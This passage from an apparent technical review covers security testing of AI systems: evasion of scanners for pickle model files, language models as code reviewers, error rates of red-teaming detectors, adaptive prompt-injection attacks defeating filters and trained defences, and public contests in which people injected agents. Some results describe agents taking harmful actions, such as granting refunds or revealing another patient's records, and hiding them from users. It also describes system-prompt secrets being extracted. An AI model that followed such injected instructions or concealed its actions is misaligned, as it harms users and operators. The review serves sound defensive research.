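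Pradhan and colleagues then tested new attacks of their own on ten scanners and four model stores. The most successful variant had an evasion rate of 63 per cent across the scanners, and one example passed every defence in a side-by-side comparison. It exploited a different kind of gap, in which a scanner accepts the name of an approved component without checking that the code behind the name is still the original. Adding names to a denylist would not help. The researchers propose changes that improved two existing tools, although they measured the improvement against attacks they had designed themselves.

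### Safer formats and restricted loading

A more reliable defence is a file format that has no place for code, such as SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. The format helps only if the software loads the SafeTensors file, and many repositories also keep a pickle version for older programs.

When only a pickle file is available, a restricted loader can refuse any function not on a short list. The machine-learning library PyTorch has included such a loader since 2022 and now uses it by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 contained a model the loader would reject. Some libraries have switched off the loader so that their own models keep working, which leaves their users dependent on scanners again.

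Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to reduce this conflict. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies the functions a harmless model from that library needs, and blocks all others during loading. In a test of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones and blocked every malicious one. PyTorch's loader loaded 22 per cent fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

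A fifth of the benign models still failed to load, so some users would be tempted to turn PickleBall off too. PickleBall blocked every malicious model in the test, but the test used a fixed collection assembled before the ShadowPickle attacks existed. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm. This would be harder than calling any function at will, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the loader as a complete defence.

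The software company could load a pickle model once, in a sandbox without network access or passwords, and save the weights in a format that holds only numbers. Its live servers would then never open the original file. This takes some work because not every model converts cleanly, but it doesn't depend on a scanner recognising the attack.

### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can search for flaws that don't match a known pattern. Given the assistant's system prompt and the code of its refund tool, the model might detect that the $100 limit appears only in the prompt. A conventional analyser has no general rule for detecting this kind of gap.

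*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025), an early comparison, tested three language models and three static analysis tools on ten small C# projects with 63 planted vulnerabilities. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flaws a tool finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The language models scored between 0.75 and 0.80, while SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code scored 0.26, 0.39 and 0.55. The models found more of the flaws, but their output was noisier and often gave the wrong line. Each project contained at most 5,500 characters, so the test provides little evidence about large programs, and newer models have since replaced all three language models.

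The 2026 experiment by Pourleyli and colleagues gives a better idea of how much checking such a reviewer creates. Attacks confirmed only 30 per cent of the weaknesses that their model, GPT-5.4 nano, reported. The other reports may not all be false alarms, because some attacks may have needed network access, which the containers lacked. Attacks confirmed none of the model's reports of code injection, one of the more serious classes of weakness.

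*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that tries to remove weak reports before a person sees them. Ordinary software first discards functions that outside input can't reach. In the encryption library OpenSSL, this reduced 15,232 functions to 390, and a language model then narrowed those to 49. A stronger model looks for flaws in the remaining functions and tries to plan an attack using only the access a remote stranger would have. If a plan seems workable, another model writes the attack and runs it in a container.

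Korda and Evron work for the security company Knostic, which publishes OpenAnt. They report that it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used projects and substantially reduced false positives. A working attack is strong evidence of a flaw, even when the tool's publisher reports it. But a list of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws the tool missed, and each filter can discard a vulnerable function that later stages never examine. OpenAnt finds entry points partly through web framework conventions, so it may have trouble with the irregular tool servers that Hou and colleagues describe. It also doesn't aim to find missing resource limits, which were among the flaws that Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed most often.

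Standard benchmarks could measure how many flaws a scanner misses, but they are poorly suited to language models. Korda and Evron point out that public test programs have probably appeared in the models' training data, and that some file names reveal the type of flaw. They cite research in which models passed tests up to 4.9 times as often when the test material had leaked into their training data. A high score on an old benchmark may therefore reflect memorization more than the ability to find flaws. A fairer test would use private code with flaws the model could not have seen, along with sound code to count false alarms.

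A model that reviews code is also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, for example through comments from outside contributors. The time and tokens these reviews require limit how widely a company can use them. In the study by Pourleyli and colleagues, the two conventional scanners took 77 seconds, while the model's review and attacks took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens. It therefore makes sense to run conventional scanners on every change and reserve the model for code that handles money, personal data or a model's output.

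## Experiments on automated prompt-testing tools

Automated prompt-testing tools attack a running system, whereas scanners for code and model files inspect its parts. The prompt-testing tools send the system hundreds or thousands of hostile messages and report the share that worked. Experiments on these tools have mostly found that the reported share is unreliable, because the tools often misjudge whether an attack succeeded.

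### How a scan works

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of one of the best-known tools. A generator connects garak to the system under test, which can be a bare model or a complete application. Probes supply the attacks, and each tests for one kind of weakness, such as compliance with requests for malware. Buffs vary the probes' messages, for example by paraphrasing them. Detectors then evaluate the replies.

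To scan the support assistant, the software company would write a short generator that posts each message to the chat page and collects the reply. garak would run its probes, log every prompt and reply, and produce a summary page. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) notes that readers can't inspect individual failures on the summary page and have to open the log file.

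Many detectors search the reply for particular words. Some look for a phrase that the attack was meant to elicit, while others count any reply without a recognisable refusal as a successful attack. Other detectors are classifiers, or general language models with instructions for grading. A few can check facts. For example, garak's detector for recommendations of nonexistent software packages looks up each package name in a public index.

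### Lists, scripts and agents

garak mostly works through fixed lists of prompts. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a set plan makes a test brittle and covers little of what someone could type. They therefore included a probe in which a second model writes new attacks in response to the target's replies. Cankurt (2026), in *Garak*, reports that version 0.15.0 added another probe that spans several messages and one for the tools that agents use.

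PyRIT, released in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024), gives the tester more control. In its multi-message attacks, the tester's script sets a goal, one model tries to reach it by exchanging messages with the target, and another model scores each reply. The project page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, now also lists a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, so the two tools differ less than they did. With the newest kind of tool, the tester states an aim in ordinary language, and an agent selects the attacks, writes the script, runs it and reports the results.

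According to NVIDIA's *garak*, the company and outside contributors update the tool, and Microsoft's red team builds PyRIT in the same way. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists garak 0.17.1 (16 October) and PyRIT 1.1.0 (4 September) as the latest versions, using release dates taken from GitHub on 9 November. The directory also reports that Promptfoo, a popular rival, now belongs to OpenAI. All three tools are open source, so customers who distrust a company's tests of its own models can at least read the detectors.

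### Four scanners in 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the tools' verdicts.

Coverage varied widely. garak supplied nearly 4,000 prompts, CyberSecEval about 1,000, PyRIT 330 and Giskard 190. Only 20 of PyRIT's prompts tested attacks that span several messages, which are the tool's main speciality. The reported success rates also varied. For jailbreaks of Meta's Llama 3, CyberSecEval reported 45 per cent, garak 39, Giskard 10 and PyRIT 7. The tools used different prompts and detectors, so their success rates can't be compared with one another.

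Every tool misclassified some replies. garak's detectors had an error rate of up to 37 per cent on successful attacks, while the model-based detectors in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable. One word-matching detector treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although it appeared in a statement that the model would produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

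Model-based detectors made less predictable mistakes. One recorded a reply as a refusal because part of it declined the request, even though the rest gave the harmful information. Another marked a proper refusal as a failure because it didn't meet a requirement that a model had made up during the test. Such errors can be more harmful in PyRIT, where the scoring model also determines whether the conversation continues. If that model wrongly records a success, the attack stops before the tester learns whether it would have worked.

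These results are out of date because Brokman and colleagues tested older versions of the tools, garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, but judging replies is still difficult.

### When failures are rare

Suppose the software company collects 10,000 replies from the support assistant, of which 1 per cent are real failures. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless replies.

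| | Real failures | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool would report a failure rate of about 3.9 per cent, nearly four times the true rate, and only about 23 per cent of its flags would be correct. Harmless replies so outnumber real failures that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. The detector's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. It classifies about 97 per cent of replies correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99 per cent correctly.

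*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports real figures close to this example. The researchers attacked two Llama models and labelled 1,040 replies by hand, of which 48 (4.6 per cent) were successful attacks. They then ran eight detectors on the same replies. The results for four of the detectors are as follows.

| Detector | Successes caught, of 48 | Harmless replies flagged, of 992 | Flags that are real | Success rate it would report |
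|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 41 | 27 | 60% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation came closest to the true success rate because its two kinds of error happened to cancel out. It missed 35 of the 48 successes, and most of its flags were wrong. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that a detector works, and an engineer who tried to fix the flagged failures would spend most of the time on harmless replies.

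### Correcting the count by hand

Testers can correct the estimate by checking a random sample of flagged replies by hand. In the support assistant example, if they read 100 of the 387 flagged replies and find 23 real failures, they can estimate that about 89 of all the flags are real.

The testers also have to read some unflagged replies, because the detector missed ten failures. This takes more work, since only about one unflagged reply in a thousand is a failure. If they read 300 and find none, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 1 per cent by the 3/n rule, or about 96 more failures. The true rate for the whole scan could then be from about 0.9 to 1.9 per cent, and chance in the first sample widens that range further.

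Another method uses the detector's known error rates. The testers subtract the rate of false flags from the share of replies flagged, then divide by the difference between the detector's catch rate and its rate of false flags:

(0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01

This calculation recovers the true rate of 1 per cent, but the result is sensitive to small changes in the detector's error rates. If the detector wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of this assistant's harmless replies instead of 3 per cent, the same 387 flags imply a true rate of only 0.4 per cent. The testers therefore need error rates measured on replies from the system they are testing.

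Published figures for detector accuracy can mislead. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 replies and found that 94.4 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. However, roughly 73 per cent of those replies were real failures, which makes a high share of correct flags easier to achieve. The study's false positive rate of 3.7 per cent is a share of all 270 replies, and as a share of the harmless ones it is about 14 per cent. If only 1 per cent of a system's replies were failures, a detector with the same error rates would produce about 15 false flags for every correct one.

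Running several detectors can help testers decide which replies to read. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the eight detectors disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 replies, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. Testers would still need to sample the other replies, because the detectors can all make the same mistake.

### What researchers have measured since

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested garak 0.13.2 on about 23,000 replies from three models, judging each reply with both garak's own detector and a general language model. The two verdicts differed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

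The researchers then used another language model as the reference for those 22 categories. Garak's detectors agreed with it 72 per cent of the time, and the first language model agreed with it 89 per cent of the time. On probes that try to elicit misleading claims, garak's detector agreed with the reference only 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would do far better, so the detector and the reference probably used different definitions of success.

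The reference also makes mistakes. It agreed with one of the researchers on 93 per cent of 200 replies. Because the reference and the model-based detector are both language models, they may make similar errors, which would exaggerate the detector's advantage. Even so, the results give a reason to choose a detector for each category, because garak's own detectors did better in four of them. Replacing only the detectors where accuracy would improve most raised overall accuracy to 88.6 per cent and added $1.66 to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them raised accuracy to only 89.3 per cent and added $5.25.

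Changing the detector can also change which model appears more resistant to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based detector measured an attack's success rate as 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the detector, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, respectively.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about model-based detectors. It compared four of them with human labels for 6,642 replies from four models under five attack methods. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the detectors did little better than chance on average. But people had labelled only replies that another detector had already flagged. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to doubtful replies and not to a whole scan. The study also doesn't show how many successful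 attacks the initial detector missed.

The study found that false successes can accumulate when an attack is repeated many times. One method tries up to 10,000 slight variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged successes that were real. Agreement among detectors did not rule out errors, because for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

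### An agent that plans the test

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim that an agent can reduce the time red teaming takes from weeks to hours. They work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform the agent runs on. The agent can choose from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 detectors. After a run, the tester can ask for a different attack on the same target without repeating the setup.

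In Dheekonda and colleagues' case study, the agent tested Meta's model Llama Scout with 68 harmful goals. It used three attack methods, with four kinds of alteration or none. It completed 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 attempts, in about three hours without anyone writing code. They report a success rate of about 85 per cent.

Their own breakdown supports a lower figure. The 85 per cent comes from dividing 573 findings by 674 attacks, but the platform classed only 401 attacks (59.5 per cent) as full successes and 20 as partial ones. That leaves 152 findings, the same as the number rated low in severity, and the totals add up only if these 152 came from attacks that the platform had classed as refusals. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so if it misunderstood a goal, both could have been affected.

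The claim about time has no measured baseline, because no human team worked on the same 68 goals. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would take days, and that they haven't formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They cite a study of 214,271 attack attempts in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. This is some evidence that automation helps, although the people who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled.

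A developer's single case study can show that the agent can run such a test from start to finish, and anyone with access to the saved replies can confirm individual failures. The case study can't show how many weaknesses the agent missed, or how well it would do against a harder target. Llama Scout seems to have been an easy target, since the reported success rate was 80 per cent even when the agent added none of its alterations.

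### What a scan of the support assistant would miss

General detectors, like general collections of attacks, do not account for the retailer's refund policy. If the assistant politely grants a $95 refund for a kettle that arrived intact, the reply would pass because it contains no malware, insult or forbidden phrase. Derczynski and colleagues likewise write that what counts as a failure depends on the context.

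As in the refund exercise, a detector also needs records of the system's actions, because the reply may not mention them. *SynChain* (2026) tested a model-based detector that had such records for agents operating computers. It agreed with human checkers on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false alarms. The sample is small, but it suggests that these records, which a scan of the chat window alone doesn't have, can make a detector much more reliable.

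A scan through the chat also can't replace the penetration testers' direct search of the index for permission faults. It tests only the routes that someone has connected. If the generator posts messages only to the chat page, it will never test the contact form, through which the planted ticket arrived.

Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a testing tool can attack the real application and whether it covers attacks through documents, web pages and tools. The software company could also extend garak with a custom generator and detector to repeat the red team's planted-ticket attack. But someone has to think of the attack route first, which is usually the job of a human-led red team.

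### Regression tests, breadth and repetition

SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft as saying that PyRIT "is not a replacement for manual red teaming" but automates tedious tasks and points to areas that deserve a closer look. NVIDIA likewise describes human red teaming as a search for novelty that complements automated testing.

These tools are most clearly useful for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after every change to check that earlier repairs still work. Once a red team has confirmed the refund attack, the company can run it 100 times after each update and check the payment records automatically. People doing this by hand would find it tedious and might skip it when busy. A passed test shows only that the old attack still fails, and an adaptive attacker would try something else.

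Broad coverage is also valuable, especially when a company is considering a model it knows little about. NVIDIA says garak covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability, far more than two testers could try in a fortnight. Even if most of the flags are false, reading the 387 flagged replies is much quicker than reading all 10,000.

Repeating a scan can reveal a change even when the detector is imperfect. With the detector in the earlier example, an update that raised the true failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent would increase flags from 387 to about 474 in 10,000 replies, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In a scan of 1,000 replies, flags would rise from about 39 to 47, which could easily be due to chance.

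An update can also change the number of flags without making the assistant less secure. If the new model phrases its harmless replies differently and the detector wrongly flags 4 per cent of them instead of 3 per cent, the total rises to 486 with no additional failures. The company should use the same prompts and detector for both versions, and read a sample of the flagged replies from each before deciding to withdraw the update.

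## Experiments with attackers who adapt

Regression tests repeat old attacks, but a thief who wants refunds will change a ticket that doesn't work. Researchers have therefore begun to test defences against attackers who adapt.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Suppose the retailer buys a runtime filter trained on a public collection of injection attacks. The retailer tests it on other attacks from the same collection, and the filter blocks nearly all of them. This shows only that the filter recognises attacks like the ones it was trained on. An attacker can keep rewording a blocked ticket, without changing its aim, until one version gets through.

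Models may have the same weakness, because their developers can train them on published attacks. AgentDojo, the benchmark used in most tests of CaMeL, comes with ready-made attacks that do not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran one of these attacks against GPT-5 Mini without any added defence. It never succeeded, whereas an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded in 75 per cent of cases.

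### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the system's response, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers used four families of attack:

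- Gradient-based attacks work from the model's internal calculations. The researchers found them unreliable and tried them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attacks that work. The attacking model had five tries in each of 32 sessions per case.
- Search uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, so near misses also guide the search.
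- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so the results show that a defence can fail but can't be used to rank all 12.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest with prompting defences. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these defences, while their own adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

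The contrast is usually less extreme. The 1 per cent figure is for Spotlighting on a model that had already been trained specifically to resist injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack got past Spotlighting 28 per cent of the time. The table gives the AgentDojo results for Gemini, and its last column gives the results of the search attack on GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini with any of the added defences.

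| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
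| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is without them. This fits the results for Gemini, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. The search ran only once per case and its results vary between runs, though a 28-point drop is probably not all chance. The researchers believe a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

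Training a model on known attacks did not help much more. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96 per cent. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every tested case against StruQ, another defence against injection, and against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.

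The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls, since those calls probably came from the retrieved text. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker had no information about MELON and in 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping MELON secret made the attack somewhat harder, but most attempts still worked.

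The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs because injected text cannot change the plans these systems follow, so most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail.

### What runtime filters stop

Three of the four filters in the table are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is not public. PIGuard did best, stopping every fixed attack on Gemini, but the search still got past it in 71 per cent of cases. PromptGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30 to 26 per cent.

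Filters also blocked useful work. Gemini completed 39 per cent of users' tasks with either PIGuard or Protect AI's filter, down from 74 per cent. If a retailer installed either filter, its assistant might no longer be able to handle many ordinary complaints.

The search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage few real attackers would have. Filters also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to between 21 and 46. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as part of a broader defence. That seems right for a filter such as PromptGuard, which barely reduced the number of tasks Gemini completed, but a filter that blocks half the assistant's work is harder to justify.

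### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence called RETA and compares it with seven existing ones. RETA trains a model to explain, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. Another model generates the training attacks and earns rewards both for attacks that succeed and for finding new kinds of attack.

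They tested the defences on two small models. The table gives average attack success rates on one of them, Qwen3-4B, for five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
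| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The two columns use different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, and this could make the adaptive attacks look stronger than they are. The undefended model provides a rough check. Attacks on it succeeded at nearly the same rate in both columns, so the easier cases are unlikely to explain why the success rate against PIGuard rose from 3 to 34 per cent. On average, the filter gave no measurable protection against adaptive attackers.

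Averaging across attacks also understates how well the strongest ones work. When He and colleagues counted only the most successful attack on each defence, the mean success rate on Qwen3-4B was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones.

RETA's result is promising but provisional. The most successful adaptive attack on it, a search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, worked in 3 of the 40 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The attackers also seem to have been weaker than in the earlier study. The search used against RETA succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B in 57.5 per cent of cases, while the original succeeded against much larger undefended models in 75 to 100 per cent. RETA's researchers tested their own defence and did not hold a contest for human attackers.

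RETA also has drawbacks. Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B completed 56 per cent of users' tasks with RETA and 69 per cent with Meta SecAlign. In some failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then followed it. A retailer therefore can't treat sensible reasoning in a log as evidence that the assistant refused a fraudulent refund.

### A filter that leaked nothing

The best result for any defence comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt and compared nine set-ups, one of them undefended. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next round. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and target, with its built-in safety filters turned off.

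None of the defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, and the researchers continued for up to 500. A filter on incoming messages failed in round 39, and instructions never to reveal credentials failed in round 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84, ranking the system prompt above the user until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt until round 277. A test of 250 attempts would have missed all these failures.

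The exception was an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two set-ups with this filter. It describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in all, so 15,000 may be the number for each set-up.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact text. If the model encoded or paraphrased a secret, the filter could let it through and the test would still record no leak. The attacker also used this count to choose which attempts to develop, so its selection did not favor attempts that produced disguised leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses such leaks.

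The paper also overstates the failure of the other defences by claiming that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the highest severity score was 0.10. Each leaked secret would have added 0.30, so this combination kept all three secrets safe throughout the test. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its product by name.

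A secret token is also unusually easy to protect because the filter can search for its exact text. The retailer's software could similarly check a reply for addresses that don't belong to the customer in the chat. Text matching couldn't identify an undeserved refund, since the reply may look the same as one granting a legitimate refund. The result supports enforcing rules in ordinary code, but each harm needs its own rule, such as the limit in the refund tool. For passwords and tokens, Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler step of keeping them out of the prompt wherever possible. If the payment credential exists only inside the refund tool, the model can't leak it.

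### Human attackers and public contests

In their contest for human attackers, Nasr and colleagues set 40 challenges and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge by writing text for a document or message that an agent would read, watching the agent's actions and revising the text.

The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29, but up to several hundred people had tried each one. Only three people attempted the full set. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. People may be better attackers, but much of their advantage in this contest probably came from how many of them took part.

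Two larger contests, both run by the security company Gray Swan AI, compared models more than defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, held in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. In one of the 44 scenarios, they tried to persuade a medical clerk's AI assistant to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent.

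*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also gives success rates by session, which are higher because a session can include many attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1 per cent. The higher rate for indirect attacks matters to the retailer because its assistant reads tickets written by strangers.

After the contest, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one query per scenario, the attacks worked in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100 per cent for most models, and by 100 queries most had failed in nearly every scenario. An attacker who did not start with a collection of proven attacks would need more attempts.

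Some of the successes were also doubtful. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent write in French against its instructions, and one participant passed the automatic judge by making the agent repeat "week-end" a hundred times. The organisers used a stricter judge when selecting attacks for the replay.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, with 464 participants, 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool. Its 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use, in which an agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Participants controlled part of one document, message or web page. For an attack to count, the agent had to take the harmful action and, in almost every scenario, hide it from the user in its final reply.

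Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 for Kimi K2 and 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant for every model throughout the contest, so attackers didn't run out of ideas.

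Tool-use agents failed most often, in 4.8 per cent of attempts, followed by computer-use agents at 3.1 per cent and coding agents at 2.5 per cent. The order differed for some models. Gemini's rate was 16.2 per cent for computer use and 8.9 per cent for tool use, and Opus also did worse at computer use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training, which would make coding agents look safer than they are. Three of the models could not process images and were tested only on tool use and coding, which also affects the averages.

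All these rates would be higher if the attacks didn't also have to hide the harmful action. Gemini took the action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The higher figure is more relevant to a retailer, which loses the money whether or not the assistant's reply mentions the refund.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper, and their companies' models did well. However, participants saw only random names for the models, and the British and American government institutes received the full data, so anyone who suspects bias can ask them about it.

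### Whether newer models resist better

In the 2025 contest, a model's release date had little connection to its resistance to attack. In the 2026 contest, robustness varied more by developer than by general ability. Claude and GPT models were the most robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a science test but had very different attack success rates.

There are some signs of progress. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A live contest would probably have found more weaknesses in Gemini 3 Pro, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against the older model but none developed against the newer one.

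Deep and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safeguards and no added defence. Each model wrote the attacks on itself, and both eventually revealed all three secrets. GPT-5.4 reached its highest severity score in 10 rounds and Claude in 300. Claude may be harder to attack, or it may have been a weaker or less willing attacker.

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks. GPT-5 Mini also resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack before failing against the search.

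Some models have probably become more robust, in that attackers need more attempts to succeed. No model in the contests resisted every attack, and developers have since released newer ones. When a developer reports a low attack success rate for a new model, customers should check how many attempts each attacker had and whether attackers could learn from failed attempts.

### How realistic the attackers are

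One objection to these experiments is that real attackers rarely get 800 queries with a grade for each. A shop can limit attempts and suspend suspicious accounts. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They follow the long-standing security rule that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors doesn't provide real security.

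This reply is convincing when a developer claims that a defence is robust, but less so for a retailer deciding whether a filter is worth buying. The retailer needs to know how much effort an attack takes. The experiments suggest that it often takes little, since the median successful search of Gemini needed fewer than 50 queries with any of the defences in the table. A thief targeting the support assistant could also get much of the feedback that the contestants had by opening a customer account, filing a ticket and asking about it.

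Limits on attempts are even less effective if attackers can practise elsewhere. In the 2026 contest, the organisers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and replayed them on the other models. Between 44 and 81 per cent of the attacks worked on each one.

Prizes also complicate the comparison. The 2025 contest paid for the number and speed of successes as well as for first successes, which encouraged people to reuse one trick many times. Contestants could also choose their targets, so the success rate of attacks on a model partly reflects who attacked it and how hard they tried. Dziemian and colleagues answer that most models in the 2026 contest faced between 130 and 160 people, and that success rates had no clear relation to the number of attackers. This makes large differences, such as the one between Opus and Gemini, more credible, but it doesn't show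 that the attackers were equally skilled.

The contests also used simulated tools, with few of the controls that a careful company would add. In the medical scenario, the rule against looking up other patients was in the system prompt, and the lookup tool accepted a patient number from the model. As with the support assistant, a permission check in the tool would stop the attack. Contest results are therefore good evidence about what a model will try to do, but they can greatly overstate what an attacker could achieve against a well-built system.

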